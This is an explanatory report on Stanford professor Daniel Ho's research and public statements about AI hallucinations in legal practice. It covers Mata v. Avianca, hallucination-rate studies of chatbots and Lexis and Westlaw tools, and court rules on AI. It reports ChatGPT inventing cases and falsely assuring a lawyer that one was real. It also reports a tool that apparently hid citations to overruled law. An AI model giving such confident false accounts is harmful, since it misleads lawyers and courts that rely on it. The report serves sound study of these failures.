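# Daniel E. Ho's public views on AI hallucinations in legal practice and the courts

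## Fabricated citations in court and Ho's part in the debate

Lawyers in the United States, and people who represent themselves in court, now often write their court papers with the help of large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and they sometimes hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact. In law, a hallucination is typically an invented case, or a real case cited for something it does not say. A fabricated citation is a reference in a court paper to a case, quotation or statute that does not exist. Fabricated citations matter because American legal briefs support their points of law by citing earlier decisions as precedent, and the judge and the opposing side need those decisions to be real. Daniel E. Ho, a Stanford University professor who works in law, political science and computer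 science, has measured these errors and has spoken about them in public since January 2024.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first case to draw wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca*, in the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority for the view that a bankruptcy suspends that limit. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) reconstructed what they did next.

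Steven Schwartz did the research. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He had never used it and thought it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and got general statements without any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up." Schwartz could not practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

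Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks and told the court that they could not locate most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support the points Mata's side had cited them for. Castel searched too and did no better, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca won a delay by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed excerpts that Schwartz had put together.

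The excerpts looked like real opinions. The leading one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of three real judges, a docket number, and a volume and page in the Federal Reporter, the series that publishes federal appeals decisions. The docket number and the page both belonged to other cases. The opinion began with a widow suing over a man's death and changed, without explanation, into a case about a passenger bumped from an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". *Varghese* cited other cases that did not exist, along with real ones that were irrelevant to the point at issue, and another of the fake opinions cited itself as precedent.

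Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT, and six of the opinions proved to be fabricated. Castel wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, and he based his decision on lawyers' existing duty to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. He gave the most weight to the lawyers' later conduct. Schwartz had admitted under questioning that he looked for *Varghese* and could not find it, and he had told the court that ChatGPT "supplemented" his research when it had supplied all of his substantive arguments. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and added that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April. On June 22, 2023, he ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whom the fake opinions named as author, ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled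 down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported.

Chief Justice John Roberts discussed hallucinations in his 2023 year-end report on the judiciary and warned that AI risked "dehumanizing the law". Ho and his coauthors cited both the case and Roberts's report in *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a post for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026) opens with Roberts's advice that "any use of AI requires caution and humility".

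### Why a language model invents a case

A language model working by itself does not look cases up or check its citations against a list of decided cases. It builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern (two parties, a volume, a series, a page, a court, a year), and a model trained on thousands of them can produce a fluent citation whether or not the case exists. Mirac Suzgun, a Stanford law and computer science student who works with Ho, gave two further reasons for fabricated citations in *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment* (2025), a Stanford Law School podcast episode. He said that the training text mixes real case law with fiction, which ordinary models have trouble telling apart, and that training to predict the next word leaves little room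 for "I don't know". When Suzgun and his colleagues asked models about cases that the researchers had made up, the models tended to answer anyway, although he said that newer ones were learning to decline.

The wording of a question can make this worse. Ho and his coauthors found that models often accept a false premise. When asked why a justice dissented, a model may give a plausible explanation even if she did not dissent. Schwartz's prompts also assumed their premise, since he asked for cases in which bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing without asking whether any court had ever held that. Asking the model to check itself did not help either, because it produced the second answer by the same process as the first. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two major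 commercial legal databases.

### Ho's work and public statements

Ho came to this subject from the study of government. He directs Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which helps public agencies deal with new technical problems. He coauthored *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report on AI in federal agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States (Stanford Law School, 2026). When he speaks about hallucinations, he draws mainly on two studies he wrote with Suzgun and others, one of general-purpose chatbots and one of commercial legal research tools.

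The January 2024 post presented the chatbot study. Ho then discussed AI errors in law on the public-radio program Marketplace in March 2024 and in Bloomberg Law, a legal news service, that July. In May 2025 he and Suzgun discussed both studies on Stanford Law School's podcast, Stanford Legal, and in July he was a guest on another Stanford podcast, The Future of Everything.

In 2026 Ho's statements focused more on institutions. In January, The Verge's article *All rise for JudgeGPT* used him as a source on how courts and judges themselves use AI. In July he coedited a special feature on AI and the judiciary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), and told Stanford HAI that the public knows surprisingly little about how legal AI performs. In August, a piece in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, proposed how the legal profession should respond.

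### How many cases there are

In that July interview, Ho spoke of "over 1,700 legal cases involving hallucinated facts, cases, and laws." He gave no source, but the number is consistent with *AI Hallucination Cases*, the running count that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, has published since April 2025. For each decision, Charlotin records the court, the party who used AI, the tool if known, the kind of error and the outcome.

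The list has grown quickly. It held 129 cases from 12 countries around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By December it had reached 712, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* noted that courts had written about 90% of those decisions in 2025. Kaste (2026), in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, gave a total of more than 1,200 in April, and Charlotin told him that ten cases had come from ten different courts in a single day. The latest exact figure comes from Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, which found 2,184 cases on Charlotin's site on October 12, 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

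Self-represented litigants, who take part in a case without a lawyer, account for 885 of the American entries, or about 59%. Lawyers, who have a professional duty to check their citations, account for 587, or about 39%, and the rest involve experts, judges, prosecutors and others. The proportions have barely changed since the start of June, when the American total was 1,058 and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found a split of roughly 60 to 40. So the list gained about a hundred American cases a month over the summer.

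For lawyers alone, Vaquill AI counted 4 American entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. Some of the increase may come from how the cases were collected, since Charlotin started only in 2025 and older decisions are easier to miss, but this is unlikely to explain most of it. The entries also vary in seriousness. Charlotin includes a decision when the court finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, and he makes some exceptions for unconfirmed allegations. Many entries record just a warning. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries carry a professional sanction. When courts ordered payment, the median amount, which mixes fines with awards of the other side's legal fees, was $3,000, less than the lawyers in *Mata* had to pay.

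Most entries do not identify the tool. Of the 117 American lawyer entries that do, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so a firm that bans only ChatGPT has not dealt with the problem.

### Fabrication and ordinary AI use

A filing enters Charlotin's database only after someone has spotted a mistake and a judge has written about it, so the database cannot show how many filings AI helped to write or what share of those contain mistakes. Ho and his colleagues studied the first question in *Detection Objection*, a paper they released in November 2026 and described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) names Ho as a coauthor of the study, and he cowrote the HAI article with five others. The team examined complaints, the documents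 that open a lawsuit, from county courts in four places.

AI detectors, which score a text by how closely it resembles machine writing, are an unreliable way to check the complaints because they do badly on legal documents. Lawyers draw on a narrow vocabulary and reuse standard passages, which leaves fewer differences between human and machine writing for a detector to pick up, and the makers of commercial detectors may not have trained them on legal text at all. The user also has to choose settings, such as the score above which a text counts as AI-written, and these can greatly change the result. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California.

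To calibrate a detector, researchers need texts whose origin they already know. Filings that cite nonexistent cases are useful because AI almost certainly helped write them, and a judge has already documented the fake citations. The Stanford team combined filings from Charlotin's database with a set of controls to make PhantomDocket, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). According to Focal News, the team used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations.

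Their second tool, ScoreMix, uses the detector's raw scores to estimate how common AI drafting is. It compares how closely filings resemble the hallucinated ones with how closely they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. Suppose a complaint scores 0.6. If complaints from 2019 often score 0.6 too, the score reflects the way lawyers write. It points to AI if the hallucinated filings cluster around that score and the older ones do not.

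Using this method, the team found signs of AI drafting in almost none of the Santa Clara complaints it examined from 2022, but in more than a third of those from 2026. San Francisco's share also passed a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Both figures exclude debt-collection suits. In Santa Clara, the share among self-represented litigants rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News, while about a third of lawyers' complaints showed the same signs.

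The estimate's reliability depends on the comparison groups. The near-zero figure for 2022 is weaker support than it looks, because the method uses filings from before ChatGPT as its standard for human writing. The hallucinated filings come from people who did not check their work. People who carefully rewrite AI drafts may leave fewer traces, in which case the true share would be higher, consistent with the team's description of its estimates as conservative. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes a related point against another study that ran detectors on court papers. It cites an experiment in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, and research showing that detectors wrongly flag people who write English as a second language. PhantomDocket addresses the complaint that nobody has tuned these tools on legal text. It does less to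 address paraphrasing, and the false-alarm rate for second-language writers would need a separate test.

Even a correct estimate would measure AI use, not error. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at HAI who took no part in the study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality." Ho thinks AI could help people who would otherwise have had little access to legal knowledge write better complaints. But he told Focal News that invented cases are not the only worry, since a model may cite nothing false and "still craft a kind of argument that really shouldn't be relied upon."

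## Whether lawyers can rely on AI for legal research

On Stanford Law School's podcast in May 2025, Ho endorsed a saying that he admitted was "almost banal": AI will not replace lawyers, but lawyers who know how to work with it will replace those who don't. His doubts are about one kind of product, the chatbot that takes any legal question and returns a finished answer. When an audience member suggested using AI only for document review and leaving high-stakes work to people, Ho was sympathetic. He named e-discovery (searching electronic records for evidence in a lawsuit), document review and deposition summaries as uses where lawyers can assess the benefits and risks "in a much more controlled way".

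In *The future of AI and the law*, an episode of Stanford Engineering's The Future of Everything, Ho described an example from his own work. A 2021 California law requires counties to find and redact racial covenants, old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a home. Two Santa Clara County employees had read nearly 90,000 pages by hand and found 400 covenants. Ho's team and the county built a model that went through five million deed records and could find the covenants in a couple of days. This model was much easier to test than a chatbot that answers any legal question, because it did one narrow task and the team could check it on deeds with known answers.

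Ho's caution about such chatbots rests on his two studies with Suzgun, which tested systems from 2023 and 2024.

### General-purpose models

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models could answer questions about American case law from memory, without a database to search. They sampled 5,000 decisions from each of three levels of the federal courts and asked fourteen kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what its central holding is (the legal rule it stands for).

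The team had the correct answers on file for nine kinds of question, such as who wrote an opinion. For these, the hallucination rate was the share of answers that differed from the file, and refusals did not count as hallucinations. The team had no answers on file for the other five kinds, which included the central holding. It asked each of those questions twice, at a setting that lets a model's answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but this method misses mistakes that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

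For questions about central holdings, the hallucination rate was at least 63%. Three Princeton researchers later checked 300 of these answers by hand and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). If those 300 were typical, the true rate was well above 63%.

Ho and Stanford HAI have given different numbers for this study, mostly because the study grew. Stanford HAI's January 2024 version covered three models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Each received more than 200,000 queries, and the error rates ran from 69% to 88%. By April the authors had added GPT-4, which had the lowest error rate, 58%. That widened the range to 58–88% and brought the total to more than 800,000 queries. In Marketplace's *AI can't handle the truth when it comes to the law* (March 2024), Ho combined the new range with "roughly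 200,000 queries", which fits the number per model. In 2025 he cited the total number of queries. He has also rounded the range to "sixty to eighty percent".

These rates combine the nine kinds of question with answers on file. The team spread its sample across years and regions, which brought in many obscure cases, so the rates do not mean that GPT-4 got 58% of ordinary legal questions wrong. The study does reflect the situation of someone like Steven Schwartz in *Mata*, who asked for case law from a chatbot that was not connected to a database.

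Such a user could not rely on the model's confidence either. The team compared how confident each model was in its answers with how often it was right. The average gap was about 19 percentage points for GPT-4 and 10 for GPT-3.5, and the models tended to be overconfident. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but its confidence was a worse guide to which answers needed checking.

### Legal research tools

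By early 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, were selling legal research tools built on retrieval-augmented generation. Such a system first searches a legal database for documents that resemble the question, comparing keywords or numerical representations of meaning. It then adds the text it finds to the question, and the language model writes an answer from both, whereas a plain chatbot answers without retrieving any documents.

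Retrieval can go wrong in ways particular to law. A system may retrieve a passage that closely resembles the question but comes from the wrong state, or from a case that a higher court has since overruled. Suzgun similarly said on the Stanford podcast that a system may pick the most recent decision when an older one from a higher court controls.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools. They wrote or collected 202 questions:

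- 80 on general legal research, including bar exam questions
- 70 on law that differs by place or has changed over time
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 built on a false premise

The researchers registered their questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before running the tests, so that they could not later pick questions that made the tools look bad. The tests ran from that day to late May.

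The team graded every response by hand, which Ho compared to law professors grading exam essays. A response counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or if its cited sources did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing authority. A fourth evaluator, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 responses and agreed on 85.4% of them.

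| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Retrieval reduced hallucinations. Without it, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in LLRX, an online journal on law and technology. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), reports the same range of 17% to 33%. When Ho says "one fifth to one third", he is rounding the lower figure up.

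Hallucination rates alone are a poor way to rank the tools. Ask Practical Law AI had a rate similar to Lexis+ AI's mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. Ask Practical Law AI produced 17 hallucinations for every 20 accurate answers, even though it drew only on practice guides written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. Longer answers make more claims, and one false claim was enough for an answer to fail.

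The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one answer, it presented a promise by the company behind the online game Second Life as the court's ruling. Ho's favorite example is an answer stating that the Nebraska Supreme Court had overruled the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

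### The dispute over "hallucination-free"

The vendors had promised much more. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". On the podcast Ho said that some companies' definition of a hallucination covered only "whether the underlying case exists".

His example is Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge who began as a joke in an after-dinner speech by a federal appeals judge. Pamela Karlan, the Stanford law professor who hosts the podcast, later put Wilgarten in a law review footnote on a dare, and she suggested that Ho's team ask the tools about him. Lexis+ AI listed *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia, as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions.

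That case exists, so the citation passes LexisNexis's test. But a Judge Brinkema wrote the decision, and the tool's own summary pointed to yet another judge, named Ellis. The decision wasn't notable either, since only one decision outside the same dispute had ever cited it. Ho suggested on the podcast that a system could retrieve Karlan's footnote and treat it as authority. The paper gives a more likely explanation for this answer, which is that the order's text resembled the question. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the short order used the word "judge" nine times.

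The weakness behind the mistake about an imaginary judge also showed up on live questions of law, where mistakes can cause harm. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, and LexisNexis's citation checker marked that case as sound. A lawyer who checked only whether the case was real and still valid would have missed the error.

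After the team had finished testing, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The company thereby conceded most of Ho's point about the wording. The narrower promise still has some value, since a link to a real document would have prevented the fabricated citations in *Mata*, but it doesn't guarantee that the document supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues noted that a tool citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be "hallucination-free" in this sense.

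The dispute with Thomson Reuters began over which product to test. The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI, and critics objected that the company's real research tool was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ho and his coauthors replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to that tool, that the company marketed Practical Law for general legal research, and that several law schools described Practical Law's AI tool as a Westlaw product. Thomson Reuters then gave them access to AI-Assisted Research, and within weeks they published results for both tools.

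The criticism was fair, since a tool limited to practice guides could not represent Westlaw. But the correction did not help the company much, because AI-Assisted Research produced nearly twice as many hallucinations as Ask Practical Law AI, along with twice as many accurate answers.

Thomson Reuters also disclosed an internal error rate of 10%, compared with the study's 33%. *There is no free benchmark*, which Ho coauthored with Guha, Zhang and others for the July 2026 PNAS feature, says that differences between the two sets of questions may explain the gap. Nobody outside the company can check, because it did not publish its questions. The Stanford team deliberately made its questions hard and said that its result did not estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. A lower rate on routine questions is therefore plausible, but even 10% is far from "nearly zero".

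### The cost of checking

If a tool errs this often, a lawyer has to check its work, and Ho argues that the checking may use up the time saved. His team found it "extraordinarily time consuming" to verify answers that could carry 13 citations, since someone had to open and read each one. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a post by his team, cites the law firm Paul Weiss, which tested a legal AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing firm measures of its benefit. The firm said checking was so laborious that any efficiency gains were hard to measure.

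Even a fairly accurate tool leaves a lawyer with a lot to check. If each citation has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then an answer with 13 citations has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.97¹³) of containing at least one error. The lawyer does not know which citations are wrong, so she has to check them all.

A careful lawyer would do some of that reading anyway, because she reads the cases she cites however she found them. The relevant comparison is between how long research takes with the tool, including the checking, and how long it takes without it. *Hallucination-Free?* did not make this comparison, because it graded answers and did not time lawyers at work. Paul Weiss's experience shows that the gain is hard to measure, which does not mean it is zero. Ho says only that checking "may undercut" the value of these tools.

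His strongest example is a design that made checking harder. Westlaw puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. Ho's team asked Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, also decide related legal claims. The tool stated the rule correctly, then added an exception with no citation. The exception's wording came from a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. The appeals decision appeared only in the list of search results below the answer.

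The team saw this pattern many times. The researchers could not see inside the product, but they suspected from its output that the software wrote its text first and then added citations, leaving out any case with a red flag. If so, the tool removed the warning but kept the bad law. Ho called the effect "extraordinarily pernicious" because a lawyer would not know where the passage came from and Westlaw had not documented the behavior.

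### Newer systems

Both studies are now old for AI research. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study of commercial tools with caution because the products tested appear to be older versions. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while they were testing it. A lawyer therefore cannot use the 17% and 33% figures to judge how today's versions perform.

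The problem may not have gone away. In an article PNAS accepted in October 2025, Guha and colleagues found little public information on how often such tools hallucinate or fail to help. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that better models have not yet led to more reliable legal products, because firms need time to adapt their work and train people. Products sold to lawyers still appear in court decisions about fabricated citations.

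There are better figures for general chatbots. Liu and colleagues found that progress on fabricated citations had partly reversed, although LLRX's article on the science describes steady improvement from one generation of models to the next. The researchers gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI has released newer models since.

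These percentages measure something narrower than those in Ho's studies, which look far worse. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as fabricated only if no such case existed or if the name and the reference did not match, so a real case cited for something not in it did not count. They also counted errors per citation, whereas *Hallucination-Free?* counted them per answer. At 6.57% per citation, a document with 13 citations would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one fabrication, if the errors were independent. The newer models also cited more cases per document than the older models, and they cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

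AI might take over the checking too, which would weaken Ho's argument about cost. To test whether it can, the Princeton team built a benchmark of 1,300 passages. Most came from appeals briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of those. The errors included nonexistent cases, altered quotations, wrong page numbers and misstated holdings. The team then gave AI agents search tools and had them look for the errors.

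OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's own agent software, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were correct. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary practice, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were bad, far more than in a typical brief.

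GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The agents worked mainly from CourtListener, a free database that lacks some decisions and often lacks the official page numbers available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Over a third of the misses that the team analyzed occurred because GPT-5 ran out of its allotted steps before reaching the citation. A checker with a commercial database and more steps would probably do better, and both companies whose models were tested have since released stronger ones.

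These results weaken Ho's argument about cost but don't refute it. An agent can already do a useful first pass, and this one found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs. But a lawyer who stopped checking because the agent flagged nothing would still miss some errors. Ho told Marketplace in 2024 that he expected such over-reliance to remain a risk even if someone solved the hallucination problem, and compared it to trusting the top result in a Google search.

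## What he asks of bar associations and judges

Judges began to regulate lawyers' use of AI months before Ho's first study measured how often it got the law wrong. On May 30, 2023, three weeks before the sanctions in *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas issued one of the earliest standing orders on the subject, which applied to every case before him. It required lawyers to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check anything it drafted against printed case reports or a traditional legal database. A week later in Philadelphia, Judge Michael Baylson ordered anyone who used AI in any way on a filing to disclose it and certify that every citation was accurate.

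### Rules for lawyers

Many other courts followed. Guha and colleagues call the adoption of disclosure rules, which require filers to say whether they used AI, "widespread". They give no number, and a reliable count is difficult because individual judges issue many of these orders for their own courtrooms. Bar associations mostly chose guidance, and by January 23, 2026, they or similar bodies had formally issued it in at least ten states and the District of Columbia, according to News From The States' *AI-generated fake content mars legal cases*.

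The main national guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) published in July 2024. It applies lawyers' existing duties to AI, including competence, confidentiality and candor toward the court, and adds no new ones. Under the opinion, lawyers need not become AI experts, but they must reasonably understand what the specific tool they use can and cannot do. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task.

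Ho objects that disclosure rules are too blunt. Under an order like Baylson's, a lawyer who used AI to fix her grammar makes the same disclosure as one who had it write the whole argument. Guha, Ho and colleagues write that such rules treat "all uses of AI as equally significant". They attribute this partly to missing information, since a court that doesn't know how often particular products fail has little basis for telling risky uses from safe ones. The same gap makes Opinion 512 hard to comply with, because a lawyer can hardly understand the limits of a specific tool if its maker publishes no error rates.

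This criticism does not fully address the reasons judges have for requiring disclosure or certification. Starr pointed out that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law, while a language model owes no duty to a client or a court. Lawyers also saw his certificate before they filed anything. A form that made Steven Schwartz check his sources outside the chatbot might have stopped him in time. Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade was worried about confidentiality, because lawyers in his court handle companies' trade secrets and typing those into a chatbot may expose them. In June 2023 he ordered lawyers to name any generative AI program they had used and to mark the text it drafted. Even a trivial use of AI can threaten confidentiality, so a rule that covers every use makes more sense for that purpose than for accuracy.

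David and Nora Freeman Engstrom, who are also law professors at Stanford, think lawyers need no new rules for AI. In *We should focus on—and invest in—AI that serves people without lawyers*, they compare AI to the outsourcing of legal work to India two decades ago. Outsourcing also caused an ethics panic, and the profession handled it with existing rules, because a lawyer who delegates work stays responsible for it. *Mata* supports their view, since Judge Castel punished the lawyers without any rule about AI. The Engstroms also find disclosure rules vague, since someone who uses a search engine with AI features may not know whether to disclose it, or even that the features are there.

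One order they criticize, from a federal court in North Carolina, does distinguish between tools. It prohibits AI in research for court filings but exempts the AI built into Westlaw, Lexis, Fastcase and Bloomberg. The Engstroms object that few people without lawyers can afford those services. Ho's work suggests a second problem, which is that a lawyer could easily take the exemption as a sign that the tools are safe. The Westlaw and Lexis tools his team tested did better than GPT-4 alone but still hallucinated often. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

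Fabricated citations have continued under both old and new rules. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that they persist despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The orders may still have prevented some cases. A fair test of their effect would compare courts that have such orders with similar courts that don't.

Some newer proposals avoid the dispute over disclosure. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a plan by the State Bar of California to make lawyers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. It also describes a Texas proposal under which anyone signing a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Both focus on citations, so a court would not have to decide what counts as AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that this question has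 helped to stall the judiciary's wider attempt to write AI rules. The proposals would address Ho's complaint about treating all AI alike, but they would not help a lawyer choose a tool.

### Training

Bar associations have also responded with courses on AI. On the Stanford Law School podcast, Ho said that many of these courses teach how machine learning works in general, down to the transformer architecture behind today's language models. He called this approach "wrongheaded" because each product has its own design and therefore its own risks. His example was the Westlaw tool that appeared to remove citations to overruled cases while keeping their reasoning. A course on transformers would not have prepared anyone for that problem, and advice to open every citation would not have helped because the relevant citations were missing.

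Ho preferred an exercise that a Stanford instructor gives first-year students. The students research a problem built around an appeals court decision that overlooked a disagreement among the federal appeals courts. After they have done their own research, the instructor shows them how several language models answered, and they can see where each one went wrong.

However, knowledge of particular products goes out of date quickly. Westlaw's head of product management told The Verge that the technology Ho's team tested is no longer on the platform, so a course about the missing citations would now describe a discontinued product. General advice, such as checking every legal claim whether or not it carries a citation, lasts longer. Ho is right that general training isn't enough, but "wrongheaded" is too strong.

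### How judges use AI

Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow, reviewed how courts use AI, and The Verge described their findings. Administrative staff use it to sort filings, answer routine questions and watch social media for threats. Judges and their clerks may use it to build a timeline of a case or search video exhibits, which Ho and Lyng-Olsen consider lower-risk. They consider translation, transcription, legal analysis and predicting case outcomes higher-risk.

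The National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, classifies AI uses differently, by their potential to violate someone's constitutional rights. According to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*, the center rates legal research and opinion drafting as moderate risk if someone actively verifies the result, and uses such as sentencing recommendations as high risk. A badly drafted ruling can also affect rights, even though a drafting tool looks fairly safe by this measure.

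Ho thinks claimants' dignity deserves protection as well as accuracy. On the podcast he said that AI might one day decide routine disability claims more accurately than the present system, which has about 1,600 administrative law judges. He then described a judge in veterans' cases who regularly hears claimants say they know they will lose and "just wanna be heard". He argued that a hearing gives people dignity even when it doesn't change the result, and that AI might free judges to spend more time on hearings.

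### Judge Newsom's trampoline

The best-known argument for letting judges use chatbots in legal interpretation comes from Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge on the Eleventh Circuit. In May 2024 his court heard an insurance dispute that depended partly on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Newsom is a textualist, so he gives great weight to the ordinary meaning of a text's words. Dictionaries didn't settle the question for him. The trampoline didn't look like landscaping in photographs, but he distrusted that impression, and "in a fit of frustration" he wondered aloud to his clerk what ChatGPT would think.

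ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering the visible features of land for looks or practical purposes, which matched Newsom's own sense of the word. He then asked ChatGPT and Google's chatbot the trampoline question. ChatGPT answered yes, and Google's chatbot listed the conditions under which the answer would be yes. The court resolved the case without defining the word, so Newsom set out his idea in a concurrence, a separate opinion that does not bind other courts.

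Newsom reasoned that language models learn from a huge range of writing, from novels to gossip magazines, and so can predict how ordinary people use words. Judges already choose among dictionary definitions and rarely explain their choice. He wants judges to publish both their questions and the chatbot's answers, and to treat the answers as one piece of evidence among several. He acknowledged that models hallucinate, miss speech that never reaches the internet, and might be open to manipulation by litigants. In a second concurrence some months later, he admitted that he had been "spooked" to get slightly different answers to the same question, but decided that the variation resembled the way real people talk. He does not want judges to ask a chatbot how to decide a case, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, although his trampoline question came close to that.

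Ho told The Verge that Newsom's approach wrongly treats a chatbot as "a lookup engine for American English". A dictionary editor or a linguist can count how people have used a word. A chatbot has also undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample answers and the company adjusts the model to produce the kind they prefer. Its answer about landscaping therefore reflects the raters' tastes and the company's choices as well as common usage, and the judge cannot tell how much each contributed.

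Ho's usual illustration is the word "delve", which ChatGPT became known for overusing. He said on the podcast that a large Nigerian workforce had rated the model's answers, and that Nigerians use the word more than Americans do. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, extend the explanation to Kenyan workers and state it as fact. The Verge is rightly more cautious, saying only that raters' regional habits are "thought to be" the cause. A small survey of raters in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, found that the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Later models may have had different raters, so the Nigerian explanation could still be correct, but it remains a hypothesis.

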